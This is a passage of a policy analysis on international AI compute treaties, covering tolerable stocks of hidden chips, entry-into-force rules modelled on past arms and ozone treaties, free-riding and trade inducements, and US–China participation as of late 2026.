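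The largest source of unmonitored compute may be chips that were monitored until their country left the agreement. If China held a tenth of the scenario's 200 million chips and withdrew, 20 million would become unmonitored at once, at least 13 times the median estimate for a covert project. Tom Davidson, a researcher quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, calls a growing stock of chips that are not allowed to do frontier research "dry tinder", because a collapse of the deal could set off a much faster race than the one it had stopped. Plan A would make each country's chips vulnerable to destruction by the other, which would deter withdrawal only if the threat was credible.

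### How better algorithms shrink the gap

Better methods make a fixed number of hidden chips more dangerous every year. If methods improve threefold a year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10^26 next year and 4 × 10^24 in five years. If negotiators lowered the cap at the same rate, the tolerable number of hidden chips would also fall by two-thirds each year.

People disagree about how much an agreement could slow this down. One critic who replied to the AI Futures Project doubts that regulators could more than halve the speed of progress, because companies would copy each other's unreported tricks faster than governments could object. *AI 2040* presents a near-total halt on AI research as the best alternative to Plan A, and assumes that progress under it would be at least ten times slower than before. *Plan A by AI 2040* considers that unrealistic without massive,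 intrusive surveillance that itself relies on AI. The AI Futures Project itself worries that a hidden project could gain a factor of ten or a hundred in a decade, or 1.26-fold to 1.58-fold a year, which falls between those two slowdowns.

The next table starts from the 79,000 H100s that could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in a year with today's methods. It shows how many would be enough to train an equally capable model later, and when that number falls below 10,000, the size that satellites can usually find:

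| Pace of progress | Yearly gain | Chips needed after 5 years | After 10 years | Below 10,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3-fold | 330 | 1 or 2 | 2 years |
| Half speed | 1.7-fold | 5,100 | 330 | 4 years |
| Tenfold in a decade | 1.26-fold | 25,000 | 7,900 | 9 years |
| One-tenth speed | 1.12-fold | 46,000 | 26,000 | 19 years |

The first row should not be taken literally over ten years. Nobody expects one chip to train a frontier model in 2036, and gains found in very large runs may not carry over to small ones. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement estimates that about 90% of past algorithmic progress depended on scale. If so, a small hidden project would benefit much less from such progress, and the lower rows would be more accurate. More efficient chips would have the opposite effect, if the hidden project could obtain them.

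Slowing algorithmic research can matter as much as finding chips. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, halving the number of hidden chips would gain a regime about eight months (ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63 years). If efficiency rose tenfold in a decade, the same reduction would gain three years.

Plan A tries to use this by holding back better algorithms and letting capability grow mainly through more chips, which are harder for a hidden project to copy. But the plan also requires developers to publish all their research, so that other countries can see what they are doing and no company gains from a secret method. A hidden project would read that research too. The group expects publication to reduce the incentive to look for new methods, because a company could not keep them to itself. One of its members, Romeo Dean, has conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress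 would have to come from regulation.

Some critics want to restrict publication, which would keep efficient methods away from small groups and most governments. It would help much less against the two countries that matter most, because their officials would oversee each other's laboratories and learn every dangerous method, which either country could then use in secret. Publishing openly makes the monitored developers easier to trust, but it reduces the amount of unmonitored compute the regime could tolerate everywhere else.

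### Tolerable gaps by aim

An agreement only has to stay safe until it has served its purpose. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, while the START treaties limited American and Russian weapons for decades before they lapsed. A government that expected only ten years of cooperation could accept a coverage gap that would be dangerous in the twentieth year, as long as it used those ten years well.

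The table below summarizes the calculations. Except in the Plan A row, a run counts as dangerous if it matches what 10^27 FLOP (or 10^24 FLOP where stated) can produce with today's methods. Nobody knows where the danger begins. If it began at 4 × 10^28 FLOP, the tolerable numbers based on 10^27 would be 40 times larger, and a one-year run would take about 3.2 million chips. This uncertainty accounts for much of the gap between the 16-chip limit of Scher and colleagues and the half-million hidden chips in Plan A. "Holds" means that the tolerable number stays above 10,000 H100-equivalents, so that outsiders have some chance of finding a single site that exceeds it.

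| Aim | Tolerable hidden stock (H100-equivalents) | How long it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning, with six months to detect and respond | About 160,000 | 2.5 years at threefold progress; 12 years at tenfold a decade |
| Cap on training at 10^27 FLOP | About 79,000 | 2 years at threefold progress; 9 years at tenfold a decade |
| Cap on training at 10^24 FLOP | About 80 | Never from outside; needs inspectors from the first day |
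| Keeping monitored developers ahead, as in Plan A | Perhaps 500,000 to 1.5 million out of 200 million | More than a decade by the group's estimate, but about 8 years at the upper figure by the square-root rule |
| Halt lasting 20 years | About 800 by the final year, at tenfold progress a decade | Outside detection is enough for the first 9 years; after that, only inspectors or informants could find so few chips |

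## Which entry rules and inducements would bring enough states in?

A strict cap on training would work only if almost every country with AI chips took part, while a looser one could work without most small states, but not without the United States or China. A treaty's entry-into-force rule determines which ratifications are needed before it takes effect, and its inducements change what a state gains or loses by joining. Past treaties suggest that weighting the entry rule by compute and limiting trade with non-members would help. Neither measure can produce a deal between the United States and China if either country does not want one.

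### Three ways to start a treaty

| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Who could block it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban (1996) | Ratification by all 44 named states | Any of the 44 | Not in force after 30 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Any 65 ratifications | No single state | In force in April 1997 |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone (1987) | Eleven ratifications covering two-thirds of world consumption in 1986 | States with more than a third of consumption | In force in January 1989 |

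The nuclear test ban treaty cannot take effect until all 44 listed states with nuclear technology ratify it, so none of them can stay out while the treaty binds the rest. This rule also gives each of the 44 a veto, so a government can withhold ratification in the hope of concessions.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the opposite weakness, since any 65 states could bring it into force, even if none of them had chemical weapons. Hungary supplied the 65th ratification in October 1996, before either the United States or Russia, which had the largest declared stockpiles, had ratified. This started a 180-day countdown to the treaty's entry into force. A country that hadn't joined by then would have no say in the treaty's first decisions and would later lose some of its trade in chemicals. The United States ratified four days before the deadline, and Russia followed in November 1997. The 65-state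 rule worked, but the treaty would have achieved little if both countries had stayed out.

The Montreal Protocol limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. To take effect, it needed ratification by a minimum number of states that together accounted for a minimum share of consumption. Small users therefore could not bring the treaty into force without larger ones, and no single small user could block it. By January 1989, ratifying states accounted for more than 80% of consumption.

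### A rule based on share of compute

A Montreal-style rule for AI would require ratification by states that together hold some share T of the world's compute. A state with share s could then block the treaty alone if

s > 1 − T.

Suppose the United States has 74% of the world's compute, in line with the Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimate of almost three-quarters, while China has 15% and Europe 5%, the shares in an article published by the OECD. That leaves about 6% for everyone else, and the rule then works as follows:

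| Required share | Who could block it | Smallest group that could start it |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | United States | United States alone |
| 80% | United States | United States and China, or the United States and everyone except China |
| 88% | United States or China | United States and China |
| 98% | United States, China, Europe as a group, or any other state with more than 2% | Nearly every state with large clusters |

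Copying Montreal's numbers would therefore be a mistake. The United States already meets the two-thirds condition alone, so the treaty could take effect with only the United States and ten countries that own no AI chips, while China stayed out. A 98% rule would have the same flaw as the test ban, which a single country can block. Malaysia might have a veto, because its Nusajaya site alone holds nearly 2% of the world's compute.

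A threshold of 88% of the world's compute gives a veto only to the two countries whose refusal would defeat the regime. But this works only within a narrow range of thresholds, and it depends on how negotiators count compute. At the end of 2025, China had about 9% of the world's compute counting only chips inside the country, and about 14% including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. On the lower count, the other states would hold about 91% and could start the treaty without China.

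A safer rule would require the United States and China by name, plus enough other states to reach a set share, such as 95%. The other states would need to contribute six of the remaining eleven percentage points, so even all of Europe refusing would not block the treaty.

The negotiators would also have to fix the date of the count, as the Montreal Protocol's negotiators did by using 1986 figures. Otherwise a state could gain a veto by building more compute while the others were still ratifying. But a fixed date would give no weight to the Emirati campus that may hold two million H100-equivalents by 2028.

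Compute shares also give almost no weight to the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, which matter because they make chips or chipmaking equipment. Adding a condition on chip production would give Taiwan a veto over a treaty that it probably could not sign. Scher and colleagues suggest following nuclear safeguards practice. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could be in place before the treaty takes effect, so the entry rule could leave out chip production.

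No entry formula can make the United States join a treaty. Under the US Constitution, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve it, so 34 senators could keep three-quarters of the world's compute outside the treaty.

### Why states free-ride

An entry rule cannot make a state want to join. If a treaty makes AI safer, every country benefits, including those that never restricted their own developers. The economist Scott Barrett, who studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

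Suppose ten identical states each have large clusters. A state that accepts limits loses 3.5 by doing so, but its restraint gives all ten states, including itself, a benefit of 1 each. If all ten join, each gains 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. But a state that leaves while the other nine stay gains 9, so every member has an incentive to leave.

The treaty shrinks until it has four members, each gaining 0.5. If one more left, each of the remaining three would receive a benefit of 3 at a cost of 3.5, so they would give up. The state that left would then gain nothing, so it stays. The other six states gain 4 each without doing anything. Barrett found more generally that treaties relying on self-interest alone can attract many members when they change little, but tend to attract few when cooperation would bring large gains.

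Trade measures can change the result. Suppose members stop trading with outsiders, and each broken trading relationship costs both sides 1. The gains to a state deciding whether to join are then:

| Other states that have joined | Join, without trade measures | Stay out, without trade measures | Join, with trade measures | Stay out, with trade measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 | −11.5 | 0 |
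| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 | 6.5 | 0 |

With trade measures, every state benefits from joining once six others are in. Before then, no state wants to go first, because an early member would cut itself off from most of its trading partners. An entry rule solves this problem. If the treaty takes effect only when seven states have ratified it, a government can ratify early without losing anything before six others have ratified too.

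William Nordhaus reached a related result for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015), which models 15 regions of the world. Without penalties, the only stable agreements achieved very little. Small tariffs on all imports from non-members held a large club together at a modest carbon price, but higher carbon prices were much harder to sustain. An AI treaty should face the same problem. A cap at 10^27 FLOP would barely burden most countries, while one at 10^24 would require much stronger inducements.

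In these models, restraint is a sacrifice. Scher and colleagues disagree because they expect superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, including the people of the country that builds it. A government that agreed with them would have no reason to free-ride. One that put the chance of catastrophe at 1% might see restraint mostly as lost revenue and military risk. The size of the inducements needed therefore depends on what governments come to believe about the danger.

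### What Montreal's trade limits achieved

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known case of trade limits in an environmental treaty. From 1990 its parties banned imports of CFCs from non-parties, and from 1993 they also banned exports to them. They later stopped importing some products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. The limits penalised outsiders and kept CFC production from moving to countries without rules. The threat was credible because preventing that move gave parties a reason to enforce the limits even if no other state joined in response.

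A non-party could avoid the limits by showing that it met the treaty's targets and reporting its data. An AI treaty could use the same exception for Taiwan, or for a government that accepts monitoring but cannot get a treaty through its parliament.

The protocol also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties created a fund to pay those countries' costs. The fund started at $160 million for three years and was to rise to $240 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. South Korea, whose exporters depended on products made with CFCs, also joined in 1992, and scholars commonly credit the trade limits for its decision. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

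The effect of the Montreal Protocol's trade limits is hard to judge, partly because so many countries joined that the parties rarely had to use them. The treaty was also unusually easy to accept. Chemical companies soon had substitutes to sell, and Barrett cites American government estimates that cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone. A large AI training run has no comparable substitute, and many governments expect military power from AI as well as profit.

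Universal membership in the Montreal Protocol did not end cheating. Smugglers sold CFCs in the United States in the 1990s, and in 2018 scientists reported new emissions of a banned CFC, a large part of which they later traced to eastern China. They detected the emissions by sampling the air, including at stations in South Korea and Japan. A secret training run leaves no similar trace in the air, so inducements for AI have to get states to accept inspections as well as sign.

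### What the AI proposals offer outsiders

MIRI, the institute behind the draft by Scher and colleagues, argues in a separate post that holdouts do harm even if they never build a dangerous system. Their companies can undercut firms that bear compliance costs, and those firms then lobby their own governments against joining. Monitoring holdouts is also expensive, especially for the first members, who have the most countries to watch and the fewest partners to share the work.

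Under MIRI's draft, states that join would get access to members' computing clusters for beneficial uses, plus technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. To support this, the members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would fund the regular budget. States that stay out would lose access to new AI chips and the machines that make them. They would also face import bans on their AI services, and then sanctions if the bans failed.

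Chip denial is the most credible of these penalties because, as with Montreal's trade limits, members would have a reason to impose it even if it persuaded no one to join: they would want to keep chips away from unmonitored places. An import ban on AI services would be harder to enforce because the services can reach customers over the internet without going through customs.

Under the draft, members would also make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world. This would partly close the gap that lets a developer set up a new company in a holdout state and hire former colleagues, but only if member states could catch and punish those who left.

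At the extreme, the draft authorises "protective actions" against any state that is building superintelligence or about to try. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centers. A state that acts would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a milder plan. An international agency would certify each country's AI regulation, and under a "Secure Chips Agreement" only compliant countries could import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that suppliers could control chips more easily than nuclear goods. Many steps in making AI chips have one to three manufacturers, while each sensitive item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59.

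Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, other countries would join the US–China deal later, as observers who barely have a vote. They would follow the rules in return for data centers on their territory, access to the AI systems, and a share of the wealth AI creates. The post argues that no other country can do much with AI, so their participation is a nice gesture but not strictly necessary. Rodriguez and Cox report a broader aim of eventually including every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain.

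Another scheme would replace national projects with a joint one. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes allocating votes in proportion to members' financial stakes, with 52% for the United States. Major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the support of two-thirds of the founding members.

| Proposal | Who starts | What joiners get | What outsiders face |
|---|---|---|---|
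| Scher and colleagues | United States and China | Supervised compute, shared costs | No new chips, sanctions, disruption as a last resort |
| Belfield | States with certified regulation | Right to import advanced chips | No advanced chips |
| Plan A | United States and China | Data centers, AI access, a share of wealth | Exclusion from those benefits |
| Forethought | United States and founding partners | Votes and a financial stake | No AI-related trade |

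Chips are probably a strong inducement for most countries. Brazil and India want data centers to run AI services, and all of these proposals would allow that. A government that wants a powerful military model would gain much less, because it could not train one on supervised chips.

### Coercion, escalation and legitimacy

The penalties work best against the countries whose participation matters least. Norway and Malaysia could hardly build large clusters without American chips. But a nuclear-armed holdout such as Russia or India could deter a strike on its data centers, and an attempt might start a war. Scher and colleagues reply that force is a last resort and that stating the threat openly makes its use less likely. The precedents they cite are mixed. Sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme, and by 2025 Iran's had led to sabotage and then air strikes.

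The legal basis for force is also weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, however dangerous the model is. Members can promise not to treat a strike as aggression, but under treaty law that promise does not bind a non-member whose data center they destroy.

States might also refuse to join because members would have few rights. Under the draft, the Executive Council can amend the agreement by consensus among its members and need not adopt suggestions from anyone else. A country such as South Korea would therefore be accepting rules that Washington and Beijing could rewrite. To leave, a state must give a year's notice and first give up or disable its large clusters. The Council would also judge whether a protective action had been justified, and because it decides by consensus,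 either founder could probably block a finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues defend the small Council as a way to decide quickly, and they expect it to admit other powerful states over time. They also point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties despite its unequal terms, and MIRI aims for membership at least as wide. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built nuclear weapons outside that treaty, so an AI agreement with equally wide membership could still leave out the governments most determined to build powerful AI.

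A voting rule could make membership more attractive without giving every state a veto. Since the early 1990s, parties to the Montreal Protocol have been able to tighten its limits by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. An AI agreement could similarly require support from the two founders and from a majority of the other members.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to Plan A on different grounds, arguing that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the countries that host data centers have their own leverage and would use it to bargain over access to technology, exemptions and security guarantees. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, the scenario puts China's new data centers in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so that each power could seize the other's if the deal collapsed.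 The hosts would receive money, jobs and a share in the AI economy. Friedman replies that this treats sovereign countries as convenient locations. The arrangement could also tempt one side to seize or destroy data centers during a false alarm.

### A deal that may never come

Entry rules and inducements matter only if the United States and China start the agreement. Friedman's main point is that the two can share a fear without having agreed on terms. Washington would probably reject Plan A because it would give China access to American research and time to catch up, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

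The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that China may not feel it needs a deal. It says the United States leads in AI models by about eight months, while China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity. It also criticizes Plan A for having no procedure to settle disputes between the two governments before they start destroying each other's chips. A member of the AI Futures Project replies that even an informal arrangement would be better than the present race, and that the United States would be more likely to want a deal if China caught up.

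The project's own forecasts are low. Friedman reports that individual authors put the chance of Plan A at 3% to 15%, while Rodriguez and Cox give 5% to 20% for Plan A or something like it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing one would slow the other. If he is right, the United States would give up less by acting first than it seems, although it would still lose part of its lead if Chinese developers kept going.

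Supporters and critics disagree less about the early steps. The staged plan by Scher and colleagues begins with joint declarations and limited data on chips, then adds advance notice of large training runs, and introduces binding limits only later. Friedman would also start with narrow obligations, such as notifications, crisis hotlines and limited access to declared civilian clusters. Two governments can begin these steps without a worldwide entry rule.

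### Participation in late 2026

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* names France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the signatories. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

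The Call would fall far short of any compute-based entry rule because it lacks the two countries with about 89% of the world's compute. Its companies matter more than its countries, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone were using about 14% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise at any time, and it cannot admit foreign inspectors against its government's wishes.

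Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera. A UN process would give smaller states the voice they lack under the US–China proposals. But a year is very short, given that the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to enter into force after its text was finished.

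Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in November 2026, but their countries still have no agreement to monitor each other's AI chips. In June, the historian Niall Ferguson had seen little sign of such an agreement. Ferguson (2026) describes a race between the two superpowers that no government effectively regulates.

Some evidence suggests that China is interested in international AI governance. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements, including a 2025 call for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". China and the United States also both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which endorsed international cooperation on AI risks. These statements show that Beijing is willing to talk about safety, but they are weak evidence that it would admit inspectors.

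Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes an administration that wants as much of the world as possible to run American models on American hardware. Denying chips to holdouts would conflict with that goal and give up some sales. But the more countries depend on American chips, the more they would lose by refusing monitoring if Washington later made it a condition of supply.

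In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of its suppliers and customers meant to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centers. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and Australia were among the early signatories, and the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, which it presents as open to all countries and especially helpful to developing ones. Either could become the core of a monitoring regime, though neither is one now.

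### Could two blocs cover most compute?

In principle, two separate regimes would cover nearly all of the world's compute. If the United States and China each monitored their own chips, they would cover about 89% of it. Adding Europe and the other members of Pax Silica would bring the total well above 90%. The American bloc would also include most of the countries that make chips and their components, so it could keep a register of new chips.

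Total coverage is a misleading measure here because it includes clusters regardless of who sees the monitoring results. American officials would have direct evidence about American and allied clusters but would have to rely on China's own reports for the rest. Each bloc could stop a private company from breaking the rules, since its government would have no reason to protect the offender. But a secret government project would go unreported, because the monitors would answer to the government running it.

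Countries that deal with both sides create a further gap. Malaysia hosts chips for American and Chinese companies and might join either bloc, both or neither. If the blocs competed for such countries, each might offer them looser inspections, which is the opposite of what trade measures are meant to achieve.

The blocs could reduce these problems by checking each other. Brazil and Argentina, once nuclear rivals, set up a joint agency in 1991 that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and vice versa. The IAEA inspects alongside them and draws its own conclusions. Two AI blocs could keep separate registers in a common format, exchange totals, and let each other inspect a random sample of declared clusters. If 2% of a bloc's 1,000 declared clusters had false records, a sample of 139 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling would make declarations harder to fake,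 but finding undeclared clusters would still depend on satellites, purchase records and informants.
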